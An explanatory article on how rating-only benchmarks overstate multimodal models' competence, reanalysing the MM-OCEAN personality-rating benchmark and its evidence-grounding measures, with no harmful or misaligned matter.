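# Why rating-only evaluations overstate model competence when correct answers are not backed by cited evidence

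## How a correct answer can lack support

A rating-only evaluation scores a model only on whether its final rating or answer matches a reference. Suppose a model is asked to judge personality from a fifteen-second video of someone talking to a camera, and it returns "extraversion: low". The reference label is also "low", so the model earns the point. The score doesn't show what the model used from the clip. It may have based the rating on a quiet voice and a dropping gaze, or it may return "low" for most people who look like this speaker.

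Multimodal language models take images, video or audio as well as text. Developers usually build them by attaching fairly small image and audio components to a large language model already trained on a great deal of text. In *C3PO*, Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) attribute "modality bias" partly to this design. A model with this bias relies too much on one kind of input, most often language, and underuses the others. It therefore has a lot of information to draw on before it uses the video. A model's expectations before it processes the input are called its prior.

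A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, each with a reference label that counts as the right answer. People assign these labels, sometimes without knowing the truth. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives the labels for MM-OCEAN, a benchmark of personality ratings, from scores that crowd workers gave speakers on the five standard personality traits. It divides the scores into five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Exact-match scoring gives one point when a rating matches the reference level and zero otherwise, then averages the points over traits and videos. If the reference is "low", ratings of "medium" and "very high" both score zero.

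Free-text answers need a looser rule, because two phrasings can mean the same thing. Mukherjee and colleagues first compare the strings and, if they differ, ask a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) whether the two answers are equivalent. Both steps still compare one answer with another. Educational testers call the multiple-choice version number-right scoring. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares scoring rules for such tests, objects that this method "cannot distinguish lucky guesses from true understanding".

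### Routes to an unsupported hit

An answer is supported if the model's input contains enough evidence to justify it. Researchers test for support in different ways, so whether a correct answer counts as unsupported depends on the study's test. The simplest way for a model to produce an unsupported correct answer is to guess. On a five-level scale, a random guess matches the reference one time in five.

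A program can get many ratings right by always giving the most common answer. In MM-OCEAN, 47.5% of the reference ratings are "medium", so a program that printed "medium" without opening the video would score 47.5%. A program that drew ratings at random, in the same proportions as the reference labels, would still score about 35%, and its spread of ratings would look realistic. The same shortcut is possible with depression ratings. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVIDIAL* that a model could earn credit by having learned that most people in a collection of interviews have no sleep problem, and that its accuracy would then guarantee little in a population where sleep problems are more common.

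A stereotype is a prior about a kind of person. Kang and colleagues give the example of a model that treats a smiling face as a sign of high agreeableness. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), a study of bias in five vision-language models, found that the models tended to attribute negative personality traits to people with darker skin and positive ones to people with lighter skin. Such guesses will sometimes match the reference. If the crowd workers who supplied the labels held the same stereotype, the guesses will match more often, and exact-match scoring will count the shared prejudice as accuracy.

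Sometimes the wording of a question reveals the answer. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) replaced the videos in the MVBench benchmark with a black screen and left the questions unchanged. Accuracy on questions about scene transitions was still 86%. Always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored only 36% on these questions, so letter frequency does not explain the result. On questions about changes of state, black-screen accuracy was just 28%, although always choosing the most common letter would have scored 44%. Lee attributes this difference to the scene-transition questions naming the thing they ask about, whereas a change of state has to be seen.

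The wording of a question and its options can help a model choose the correct answer even when no single phrase gives it away. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, audited six video benchmarks. On EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about first-person videos, a simple rule applied to the text of the question and options, without a model, scored 29.7%. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% without the video and 80.6% with it. When the researchers kept the video but replaced the question and options with an instruction to name a letter, accuracy fell to 19.6%, which is chance.

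The last way a correct answer can lack support is that the model memorised it. Test items get into training data when a developer's crawler collects the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) adds that paraphrases can survive filters that look for exact copies, and *MMBench-Live* (2026) notes that multimodal tests may leak through their images as well as their text. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues in which some commercial models could guess wrong options that the experimenters had masked. This suggests memorisation, because knowing a subject gives little help in reproducing a particular wrong answer that a test-writer invented. The evidence is rarely this clear. Piercy and colleagues decline to infer memorisation from their own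 results, since language priors and quirks in the items would also raise accuracy above chance.

### How much guessing adds

For blind guessing, at least, the inflation is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of items that a model can solve and k the number of options. If the model picks at random on all the other items, its expected accuracy is

A = s + (1 − s)/k

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 four-option items and guesses on the other 40. It should guess about 10 of them correctly and score 70%, so one in seven of its correct answers is a guess. Guessing adds more to a weaker model's score. A model that solves only 20 items would score about 40%, and half of its correct answers would be guesses.

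If the assumption holds, solving the formula for s gives s = (A − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, averages this quantity over its single-answer questions and calls it chance-adjusted accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses the same algebra to set an upper limit on how well confidence signals can perform, because nothing computed from a model's own output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one.

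The formula assumes that a model either solves an item or guesses blindly, but a model can also have partial knowledge. Suppose a model solves 40 items out of 100 and can rule out two of the four options on the other 60. If it guesses between the remaining two, it gets 30 more right on average and scores 70%, the same as the model that solved 60 and guessed blindly on the rest. The formula credits both with 60. As Althoubi observes, partial knowledge means that the true share of solved items is lower than the formula implies. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) measures something close to this by pooling the options of several questions, so that a model has to choose among perhaps twenty candidates. The resulting drop in accuracy is the "elimination credit", the part of the score that came from choosing the least implausible of a few options.

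Priors cause larger errors in the formula. For a program that always prints "medium", with A = 0.475 and k = 5, the formula gives 34% of the items as solved, although the program solves none. It also gives 34% for Gemini's score on EgoSchema without the video.

Changing the marking scheme corrects only for blind guessing. Under negative marking, a wrong answer on a four-option item loses a third of a point and an abstention scores zero, so a blind guess is worth zero on average. But a model that can narrow four options to two from the wording alone still gains an average of a third of a point per guess. Memorised answers also still count as solved under any correction for guessing. To find out how many correct answers have support, evaluators have to test each one.

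### One hundred items, sorted twice

Suppose someone checks a model's answers to 100 items, recording whether each answer matches the reference and whether the cited evidence supports it. The following counts are for an invented Model A.

| Model A | Passes the test of support | Fails the test of support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

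How to interpret the ten items in the lower left depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether the model can identify the relevant behaviour, these are clips on which the model picked out the quiet voice and lowered gaze but still rated the speaker "medium". If it is meant to check whether the input justifies the answer, these are items on which the evidence and the reference label disagree, and the label may be wrong.

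Accuracy uses only the right-hand column. Suppose Model B has the same totals for right and wrong answers but the opposite split among its correct answers, with 15 supported and 45 unsupported.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all items | 60% | 60% |
| Unsupported share of correct answers | right and unsupported ÷ right | 25% | 75% |
| Unsupported-correct share of all items | right and unsupported ÷ all items | 15% | 45% |
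| Joint success rate | right and supported ÷ all items | 45% | 15% |

The two models tie on a rating-only leaderboard. The last two measures always add up to the accuracy, so accuracy and any one of the three lower rows determine the other two. All three are still worth reporting because each is easy to misread alone. For example, a Model C might decline 70 items and get 20 of the other 30 right, 5 with support and 15 without. Because it answers so few items, its unsupported-correct share of all items is only 15%, the same as Model A's, even though three quarters of its correct answers lack support.

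In MM-OCEAN, the Prejudice Rate (PR) is the unsupported share of correct answers, and the Holistic-Grounding Rate (HR) is a joint success rate that also requires the model's written reasoning to pass. Xu and colleagues' Unsupported-Correct Rate (UCR) is a share of all planned predictions, excluding those whose evidence reference is unresolved. They report the share among correct predictions separately, as "hit caliber". At 60% accuracy, a PR of 50% therefore means 30 unsupported correct answers per hundred items, while a UCR of 50% means 50.

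In the MM-OCEAN results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick were almost equally accurate, rating 56.0% and 55.9% of traits correctly. But among the videos that each model rated correctly (at least three traits out of five), GPT-5.5 failed the test about behavioural cues on 15.5% and Llama-4-Maverick on 64.5%. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests on 28.0% of videos, compared with 5.8% for Llama-4-Maverick. Kang and colleagues call the general pattern of correct ratings without grounded evidence the Prejudice Gap.

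### Four questions about evidence

"Support" has had slightly different meanings in the last few paragraphs, and usage in the literature is no more consistent. The term "grounding", which refers to the link between an answer and particular evidence in the input, covers at least four questions that can have different answers for the same item.

An answer can be correct even when the input contains no evidence for it. Xu and colleagues describe an interview in which nobody mentions sleep. A model predicts "no sleep disturbance", and the clinical label agrees. No model could have justified that answer from the transcript, because not mentioning a symptom is different from denying it, even though both can carry the same label. The lack of support is a fact about the item and the answer, and Xu and colleagues add that it implies nothing about how the model reasoned.

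The low-extraversion clip may well contain a lowered gaze, but a model should not rely on that cue if it cannot locate it. Testing whether it can takes an extra probe, such as a multiple-choice question about when a gesture occurs. A pass shows that the model can pick out that cue when asked, but not that the cue shaped the rating.

*VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, requires a model to mark the pixels that support its answer. A prediction counts as fully correct only if both the answer and the marked region are right, and this joint success rate is the benchmark's main standard. The marked region also gives a human checker something to inspect beyond the answer itself.

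A citation doesn't show that an answer depended on the evidence, because a model can find the citation afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which concerns systems that retrieve documents and cite them, uses the capital of Germany as its example. A model that already has "Berlin" from training finds a document that agrees and cites it. The citation is accurate but played no part in producing the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalisation. Rewarding correct answers does not seem to prevent it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, trained by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, with the models they started from. The rate of post-rationalisation did not measurably change in eleven of twelve comparisons, and it rose by three percentage points in the other.

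One way to test whether a model's answer depends on the evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *VisualFLIP* with pairs of images that differ in one small respect, chosen so that the correct answer to the same question flips. They conclude that getting both images right and responding to the change are "related but distinct". A cruder method is to remove the input. Lee subtracts accuracy on a black screen from accuracy on the real video. On 547 questions from another benchmark, Video-MME, Lee found two models whose accuracies with the video (60.3% and 64.4%) were too close to separate statistically, while their black-screen accuracies clearly differed. That result is shaky, because both findings held together only half the time when Lee resampled the questions.

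Evidence dependence has to mean dependence on the relevant evidence, and removing the whole video doesn't test for that. A rating based on the speaker's skin colour would change or vanish on a black screen just as a careful rating would. To learn whether "low extraversion" rested on the quiet voice, an experimenter would have to alter the voice and leave the face alone.

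## Personality ratings from video: the MM-OCEAN experiment

Psychologists commonly describe personality with the Big Five traits, whose initials spell OCEAN: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth towards others) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). MM-OCEAN takes its clips and reference ratings from an older competition, so readers need to know something about how that competition measured the traits to interpret the results.

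### First impressions as numbers

In 2016 ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning competitions, challenged research teams to predict the Big Five personality traits from video. Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe the dataset, First Impressions, in *ChaLearn LAP 2016*. The organisers cut 10,000 fifteen-second clips from about 3,000 YouTube videos of one person talking to a camera in English. They considered giving the speakers personality tests but decided that such tests gave biased and variable results, so they asked strangers to judge the speakers' personalities instead.

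Crowd workers watched two clips at a time and were told to imagine they were screening job candidates. They picked the person who seemed more friendly (extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organised (conscientiousness), imaginative (openness) or comfortable (the inverse of neuroticism). These pairings come from ChaLearn's *Data description*. Because the neuroticism scale is inverted, a high score on it means a calm person.

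Comparing pairs avoids the problem that one worker's harsh score may equal another's lenient one. The organisers collected comparisons for 321,684 pairs and converted them into scores with a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It gives each clip i a score s_i for a trait, and assumes that a worker will pick clip j over clip i with probability

P(j over i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_j − s_i))

Two clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the higher-scoring clip's chance grows with the gap between the scores. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the workers' actual choices most probable. The competition then used scores between 0 and 1. These scores measure apparent personality, meaning how someone comes across to strangers, and a speaker's friends might well rate the speaker differently.

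The original data cannot show how much people agreed, because different workers saw different pairs. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining First Impressions*, therefore asked 12 people to judge the same 100 pairs. Their choices were more consistent than chance on every trait. They were most consistent on who seemed organised and least consistent on who seemed imaginative.

ChaLearn graded the teams only on how close their numbers came to the crowd's. The rule in ChaLearn's *2016 Looking at People ECCV Challenge* is 1 minus the absolute distance between the predicted score and the reference score, averaged over clips and traits. ChaLearn's *Apparent Personality Analysis* forum lists the winning team at 0.913. That looks close to perfect, but most people's scores lie near the middle of the scale, so a program can get close to them without watching anything. Ponce-López and colleagues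 also report a stricter version,

A = 1 − Σ|t_i − p_i| / Σ|t_i − t̄|

where t_i is the reference score for clip i, p_i is the prediction and t̄ is the average reference score. A program that predicts the average for everyone now scores 0. The winner scored 0.40. Taken together, the two results imply that predicting the average would have earned about 0.85 under the original rule.

Neither rule tests why a program gave a score. A 2017 follow-up added a round in which teams had to justify in words whether a speaker should get a job interview. Escalante and colleagues report that a jury graded the text for clarity, relevance and soundness. But the explanations concerned the interview recommendation, and none of the criteria covered whether the behaviour mentioned had occurred in the clip. Numerical scoring remains common. *EMMR* (2026), a system for assessing personality from recorded interviews,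 is compared with other models on the error of its predicted scores, and *OpenAHBU* (2026), a toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, still uses the ChaLearn clips and their 0-to-1 scores.

### Building a test of evidence

Kang and colleagues took 1,104 clips from ChaLearn's test set and gave models a more demanding task, called Grounded Personality Reasoning. A model has to rate each trait, explain the rating, and link it to at least one behaviour observed in the clip. It also has to answer separate questions about such behaviours. Grading this task required a record of what people do in the clips, and ChaLearn had never made one.

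Language models drafted a record of the behaviour in each clip, and people checked it. A model called the Observer received each clip with its transcript and listed the smallest behaviours it could separate, such as a single raised eyebrow or a brief pause. It recorded facial expressions, actions, sounds and background details with their start and end times, and was instructed not to interpret them. Twenty-four trained annotators then judged 45,609 of these drafts. They accepted 78.2%, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9%, and they added 605 behaviours that the model had missed. On the 147 clips that two annotators judged, their verdicts agreed 77% of the time. The released dataset contains about 13,500 observations, or roughly 12 per clip.

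A second model, the Psychologist, linked the observations to the traits. It took the reference level for each trait as given and justified it by citing at least one verified observation. So annotators checked that the behaviours occurred, but the link from behaviour to trait began as a model's explanation of the crowd's rating.

A third model, the Examiner, used the observations and justifications to write seven multiple-choice questions per clip, one of each kind below.

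| Kind of cue question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Personality attribution | Name the trait that the behaviour in a given interval most supports |
| Counterfactual | Say which trait rating would change most without that behaviour |
| Temporal-causal | Pick the sequence that links the speaker's actions across the clip |
| Mixed emotion | Characterise the speaker's emotional state during an interval |
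| Micro-expression | Pick the interval in which a small, relevant facial change occurs |
| Spatial localisation | Say what is happening in a marked region of the frame at a given moment |
| Temporal-spatial | Pick both the time and the place of a gesture |

Each question has one correct option and five wrong ones, which the Examiner wrote to catch particular shortcuts. Some wrong options are plausible from the words alone, some fit a different moment in the clip, and some are almost correct. For example, one question asks about the speaker's mouth at 12.6 seconds. The correct answer is that it opened for emphasis, and the wrong options include "active chewing" and a slight smile.

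A fourth model, the Aligner, checked the questions for impossible timestamps and for answers that contradicted the trait justifications. Kang and colleagues then tried to remove questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, the weakness that Piercy and colleagues found in EgoSchema. Two text-only models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, answered every question without the video or the observations, and Kang and colleagues removed the questions that both got right. Questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in, so the filter reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out. Finally, expert reviewers compared the remaining questions with the clips, corrected an option in about 7% of them and dropped about 1.5%.

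The released benchmark has 5,320 questions, an average of 4.8 per clip. The paper's table of question difficulty covers 8,475, so some of the published analyses may include questions from outside the filtered set.

### From three tasks to four rates

The first task is to rate each of the five traits, which Kang and colleagues score by exact match.

The second task is an open-ended explanation, which GPT-4o-mini grades from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria: whether the explanation draws on behaviour from across the clip, whether that behaviour implies the rating, whether the behaviour is observable, and whether it points in the right direction (high or low). The judge compares the explanation with the verified observations and the reference rating, without watching the video.

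The cue questions are the third task. A model guessing at random would get one in six right.

Kang and colleagues also grade each task as pass or fail for each video, because average scores can't show whether a model succeeds at all three tasks on the same video. A model passes the rating task if it gets at least three of the five traits right, the explanation task if its explanation averages at least 7 out of 10, and the cue test if it answers at least half of the video's questions correctly. When a video has all seven questions, passing requires four correct answers, which random guessing would reach less than 2% of the time.

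Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the results of the rating, the explanation and the cue test, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The four rates are then

PR = P(r₃ = 0 | r₁ = 1)

CR = P(r₂ = 0 | r₁ = 1)

IR = P(r₁ = 0 | r₃ = 1)

HR = P(r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 1 and r₃ = 1)

where the vertical bar means "among the videos for which". PR is thus the share of correctly rated videos on which the model fails the cue test, and HR the share of all videos on which everything passes. The Integration-failure Rate (IR) starts from the videos on which the model passes the cue test, and gives the share that it still rates wrongly.

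Kang and colleagues define the Confabulation Rate (CR) inconsistently. Their introduction describes it as "plausible rationale, wrong cues", but a later passage describes it as "right rating, incoherent reasoning". The formula matches the later description, since it calculates CR as the share of correctly rated videos on which the explanation fails and does not use the cue questions.

In a hypothetical set of 100 videos, a model rates 60 correctly, passes the cue test on 50, and does both on 40. Its PR is 20/60, or 33%, and its IR is 10/50, or 20%. If its explanations pass on 30 of the 60 correctly rated videos, its CR is 50%. HR has to be counted video by video, because it could still be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on how many of those 30 videos are among the 40 where the model also passed the cue test.

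The paper's abstract reports PR as a share of "correct ratings", but the formula counts videos. A video with three correct traits and two wrong ones counts as a pass for rating, and its cue questions don't have to be about the traits the model got right.

### Results for 27 models

Kang and colleagues tested 13 closed models, available only through their companies' own services, and 14 open ones, which anyone can download. The oldest, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024, and the newest, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were available by early May 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but nobody appears to have published MM-OCEAN scores for them.

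Rating accuracy was modest, averaging 49.7% across the 27 models. Always answering "medium" would have scored 47.5%, and eight models did worse than that. Neuroticism was the hardest trait, with an average accuracy of 37.7%, compared with 49% to 55% for the others. Kang and colleagues suggest that inner states are hard to infer from fifteen seconds of video. But ChaLearn stores this trait in reverse, and they do not say whether they corrected for that before comparing, so the labels could account for some of the low accuracy.

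Most models did much worse once the cue questions counted. The mean PR was 51.3%, so on average a model failed the cue test on about half of the videos it had rated correctly. The mean HR, the share of videos on which a model passed all three tests, was 10.4%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest HR, at 33.5%, and two open models, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, had an HR of zero. Kang and colleagues measure the Prejudice Gap by high PR, low HR, and rankings that change between rating and evidence. They call a failed cue test "prejudice", but failing it doesn't by itself show that a model used a stereotype.

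The table gives the results for eight of the models. The ranks are out of 27, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Model | Rating accuracy | Rank | HR | Rank | PR | CR | IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 1 | 33.5% | 1 | 17.2% | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 3 | 28.0% | 2 | 15.5% | 46.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 2 | 27.4% | 3 | 10.8% | 53.2% | 33.4% |
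| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 16 | 17.9% | 5 | 33.0% | 46.1% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 25 | 16.9% | 6 | 28.0% | 43.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55.7% | 6 | 11.3% | 13= | 29.8% | 75.4% | 39.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.9% | 4 | 5.8% | 16 | 64.5% | 75.8% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 7 | 4.5% | 18 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 38.3% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro are only four percentage points apart on rating accuracy. Yet GPT-4o failed the cue test on 69.7% of the videos it rated correctly, compared with 10.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o's ratings alone showed no sign of these failures. Its overall mix of low, medium and high ratings was closer to the crowd's than any other model's.

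Rating accuracy can also understate progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, it rose only from 53.3% to 56.0%, while accuracy on the cue questions more than doubled, from 31.9% to 66.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash moves furthest when HR replaces rating accuracy, climbing from 25th place to sixth. It rated people too highly, answering "high" for 48.9% of traits, while the crowd's scores put only 30.4% at that level. Its IR shows that it misrated 59.0% of the videos on which it passed the cue test. This looks more like poor calibration than poor observation. GPT-5.4 climbs 11 places, while Llama-4-Maverick drops 12 and GPT-4o drops 11. Kang and colleagues call models that rate better than they handle the other two tasks "confident raters", and models with the opposite profile "cautious reasoners".

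Gemma-4-31B ranks fifth on a plain average of the three tasks but ties for 13th on HR. Kang and colleagues infer that it succeeds on rating and cue questions for different videos. Its PR of 29.8% suggests another reason, because it means the model passed the cue test on about 70% of the videos it rated correctly, so the two successes usually coincide. The losses come mainly from its explanations, which scored below 7 out of 10 on 75.4% of those videos. Slightly low explanation grades reduce HR much more than the plain average because HR applies a pass mark.

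The same pass mark keeps HR low even for the leading models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a video correctly, it rarely failed the cue test, but its explanation failed more than half the time. Across all 27 models, the average CR is 69.4%, well above the average PR. Of the judge's four criteria, models scored lowest on covering the evidence, because they cited few specific behaviours.

Kang and colleagues recalculated HR under 27 combinations of pass marks to test how much the choice matters. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.925 against the original, but raising the pass mark for explanations from 7 to 8 cut the best HR from 33.5% to about 4.7%. HR is therefore much more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any of them truly understands a person.

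### Where the cue questions are hardest

Closed models outperformed open ones mainly on the cue questions. The next table compares the three best closed models with the three best open ones on each task. Kang and colleagues report the gap as a percentage of the closed models' score.

| Task | Best three closed | Best three open | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating accuracy | 59.1% | 55.8% | 5.6% |
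| Explanation grade (out of 10) | 6.63 | 6.39 | 3.6% |
| Cue-question accuracy | 67.8% | 49.8% | 26.6% |

Open models do almost as well as closed ones on ratings and explanations, but score 18 percentage points lower on the cue questions. Size doesn't account for the gap, since the best open model on these questions was Gemma-4-31B, which scored 57.0% and beat open models roughly ten times larger. The average PR shows a similar gap, at about 40% for the closed models and 62% for the open ones.

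Models scored highest on temporal-causal questions, which required picking a plausible sequence of events, with an average accuracy of 64.8%. They averaged 54.8% on mixed emotion, 53.6% on counterfactuals and 41.7% on attributing a behaviour to a trait. Accuracy was lowest on questions that required an exact place or moment, averaging 37.4% on questions about both time and place, 34.6% on micro-expressions and 30.7% on spatial localisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model on the cue questions overall, scored only 57% on spatial localisation.

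The gap between closed and open models is also widest on these three kinds of question, at about 20 percentage points each, compared with 6 to 11 on the other four. The questions may be hard partly because the models received frames sampled at even intervals, and a facial change lasting a fraction of a second could fall between two frames.

### Two correct ratings of the same speaker

Kang and colleagues illustrate PR with a clip of a young man talking about the video-editing software he uses and the software he would like to use. The reference rating for his extraversion is "low". GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both answered "low", so each gets the point under exact-match scoring.

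Their explanations are also hard to tell apart. GPT-4o mentioned a calm, measured tone and little outward energy, and inferred that the person prefers introspection to company. Gemini 3 Flash mentioned a low-energy voice, few expansive gestures and frequent looks away from the camera. The judge gave the explanations 7.8 and 8.2 out of 10, both above the pass mark.

The models then answered a cue question about which trait the speaker's behaviour between 4.9 and 8.7 seconds most directly supports. According to the verified observation, his gaze drifts down and to the left while his face stays neutral and he keeps talking. In the answer key, this is a sign of inward attention and therefore of low extraversion. Gemini 3 Flash chose that option. GPT-4o chose high conscientiousness, on the grounds that the behaviour showed a deliberate and careful thought process. Kang and colleagues report that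 Gemini 3 Flash also answered the other six questions about the clip correctly, while GPT-4o got all six wrong.

They conclude that only Gemini 3 Flash could locate the behaviour behind the rating. This question doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it supplied the time interval and the model only had to interpret the behaviour. GPT-4o may have missed the change in gaze, or it may have detected it and treated it as a sign of careful thought, which isn't an absurd interpretation of someone looking away mid-sentence. Its written explanation slightly favours the first possibility, since it never mentions where the man was looking.

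## What the MM-OCEAN figures can and cannot show

Kang and colleagues treat a correct rating with a failed cue test as a prejudgement of the speaker. They define a rating that cites no behavioural cues as "a prejudice, not a perception". PR instead counts videos on which a model rated at least three traits correctly and then got more than half of a separate set of multiple-choice questions wrong. A model that relied on a stereotype could produce that result, but so could a model that struggled with the questions.

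### How far "medium" gets

The only baseline on the MM-OCEAN leaderboard is random guessing, at 20%. The models' average accuracy of 49.7% is far above that, but only 2.2 points above the 47.5% scored by always answering "medium". The models therefore look more skilled when compared with random guessing, where their average covers 37% of the distance to a perfect score, than when compared with always answering "medium", where it covers only 4%.

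The models compare even less well on the size of their errors. Based on the published mix of reference ratings, a program that always answered "medium" would be off by 0.57 levels on average. Seventeen of the 27 models had larger average errors, including Claude Opus 4.6 (0.59) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.61). Kang and colleagues prefer exact-match accuracy as their main measure because about 80% of errors are off by one level, so average error barely separates the models.

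The "medium" program would also pass the rating task on many videos. If each reference rating had an independent 47.5% chance of being "medium", at least three of the five would be "medium" on about 45% of videos. The cue test is worth having because this program would have to guess the answers and would usually fail.

Most of the models do more than give the most common answer, though. GPT-4o distributed its ratings across the levels much as the crowd did, and it matched the reference on 53.3% of traits. Random ratings in the same proportions would match about 36%. InternVL3-8B, by contrast, answered "medium" 72.6% of the time and matched the reference on 43.8% of traits, only slightly above the roughly 40% expected by chance from its mix of ratings.

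Other researchers have found the same bias towards the middle of a scale in a medical setting. In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave four commercial models the scoring rules and 597 drawings, about 100 at each score. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about as often as the best system trained for the task. But it gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings with a human score of 5, and a 0 to only 35% of those with a human score of 0. It scored most of the others one point closer to the middle.

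Better prompting helped only partly. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five at each level, it correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5 and 41% of those that deserved a 0. When they removed the medical vocabulary from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, GPT-5 correctly scored just 5% of the drawings that deserved a 5. They conclude that the model can use the top score but tends to avoid it, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to more of the drawings that deserved a 4 than of those that deserved a 5, which suggests at least as strongly that it has trouble telling the two apart.

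A drift towards the middle raises accuracy in MM-OCEAN, where nearly half the reference ratings are in the middle, but lowers it on the clock drawings, where all scores are about equally common. GPT-5.5 used the two extreme levels for 0.9% of traits, compared with 4.3% in the crowd's scores. A correct "medium" is therefore weak evidence that a model perceived anything about the speaker. Reporting accuracy separately for each reference level, as Zhang and colleagues do for the clocks, would show how much of each model's score comes from the middle.

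### Do models fail the cue test less often when they rate wrongly?

Suppose a model fails the cue test on half of the videos it rates correctly. If it also fails on half of the videos it rates wrongly, it is equally bad at cue questions whether its rating is right or wrong. PR alone can't show whether correct ratings are linked to missing evidence, because it leaves out the wrongly rated videos.

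Kang and colleagues don't report the missing comparison, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The Integration-failure Rate (IR) is the share of videos with a passed cue test that the model still rates wrongly, so 1 − IR is the share it rates correctly. If success at rating has nothing to do with success on the cue questions, 1 − IR should equal the share of all videos that the model rates correctly. That overall share can be estimated from a, the model's accuracy on single traits, by adding up the chances of getting exactly three, four and five traits right:

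R = 10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵

In the table, accuracy and 1 − IR come from the published results, and R is the estimate.

| Model | Accuracy on single traits | Estimated share of all videos rated correctly (R) | Share rated correctly when the cue test is passed (1 − IR) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1% | 75.1% | 71.3% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 63.5% | 66.6% | +3.1 |
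| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% | 61.1% | 63.5% | +2.4 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.9% | 61.0% | 62.6% | +1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55.7% | 60.6% | 60.8% | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 56.2% | 61.7% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 47.6% | 51.3% | +3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.6% | 45.5% | 54.5% | +9.0 |

The two shares differ by at most four percentage points for 20 of the 27 models. Passing the cue test seems to raise the chance of a correct rating by only about three points on average.

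The same figures give a rough answer to the original question. Cue failures look a little less common behind correct ratings than behind wrong ones, and for some models the difference is very small. Out of 100 videos, GPT-5.5 rates about 61.1 correctly and, given its PR of 15.5%, passes the cue test on 51.7 of those. These make up 63.5% of all its cue-test passes, so it must pass on 81.4 videos altogether. The other 29.7 passes fall among the 38.9 videos it rates wrongly, so it fails the cue test on about 24% of those. By the same method, GPT-4o fails on about 76% of wrongly rated videos (70% of correctly rated ones), and Llama-4-Maverick on about 67% (65%).

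These estimates are fragile. If R for GPT-5.5 were 63.5% instead of 61.1%, the failure rates on correctly and wrongly rated videos would be identical. For Gemini 3 Flash, the method gives a failure rate slightly below zero on wrongly rated videos, which is impossible, so R must be too high for that model. The likely cause is the assumption that getting one trait right is independent of getting the other four right. If correct ratings cluster on easy videos, the true share is closer to the model's accuracy on single traits, which is lower than R for strong models and higher for weak ones. Treating the traits as equally hard matters much less, since using the five published trait averages separately changes the average result by less than a tenth of a point. For the weakest models, 1 − IR is also noisy, since GPT-4o-mini probably passed the cue test on only about 110 videos.

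The model rankings are stronger evidence that PR mostly measures skill at cue questions. Ranking the 27 models by PR gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the cue questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.99, and no model moves more than two places. The headline finding that about half of correct ratings lack grounding is therefore close to saying that models fail the cue test on about half of all videos.

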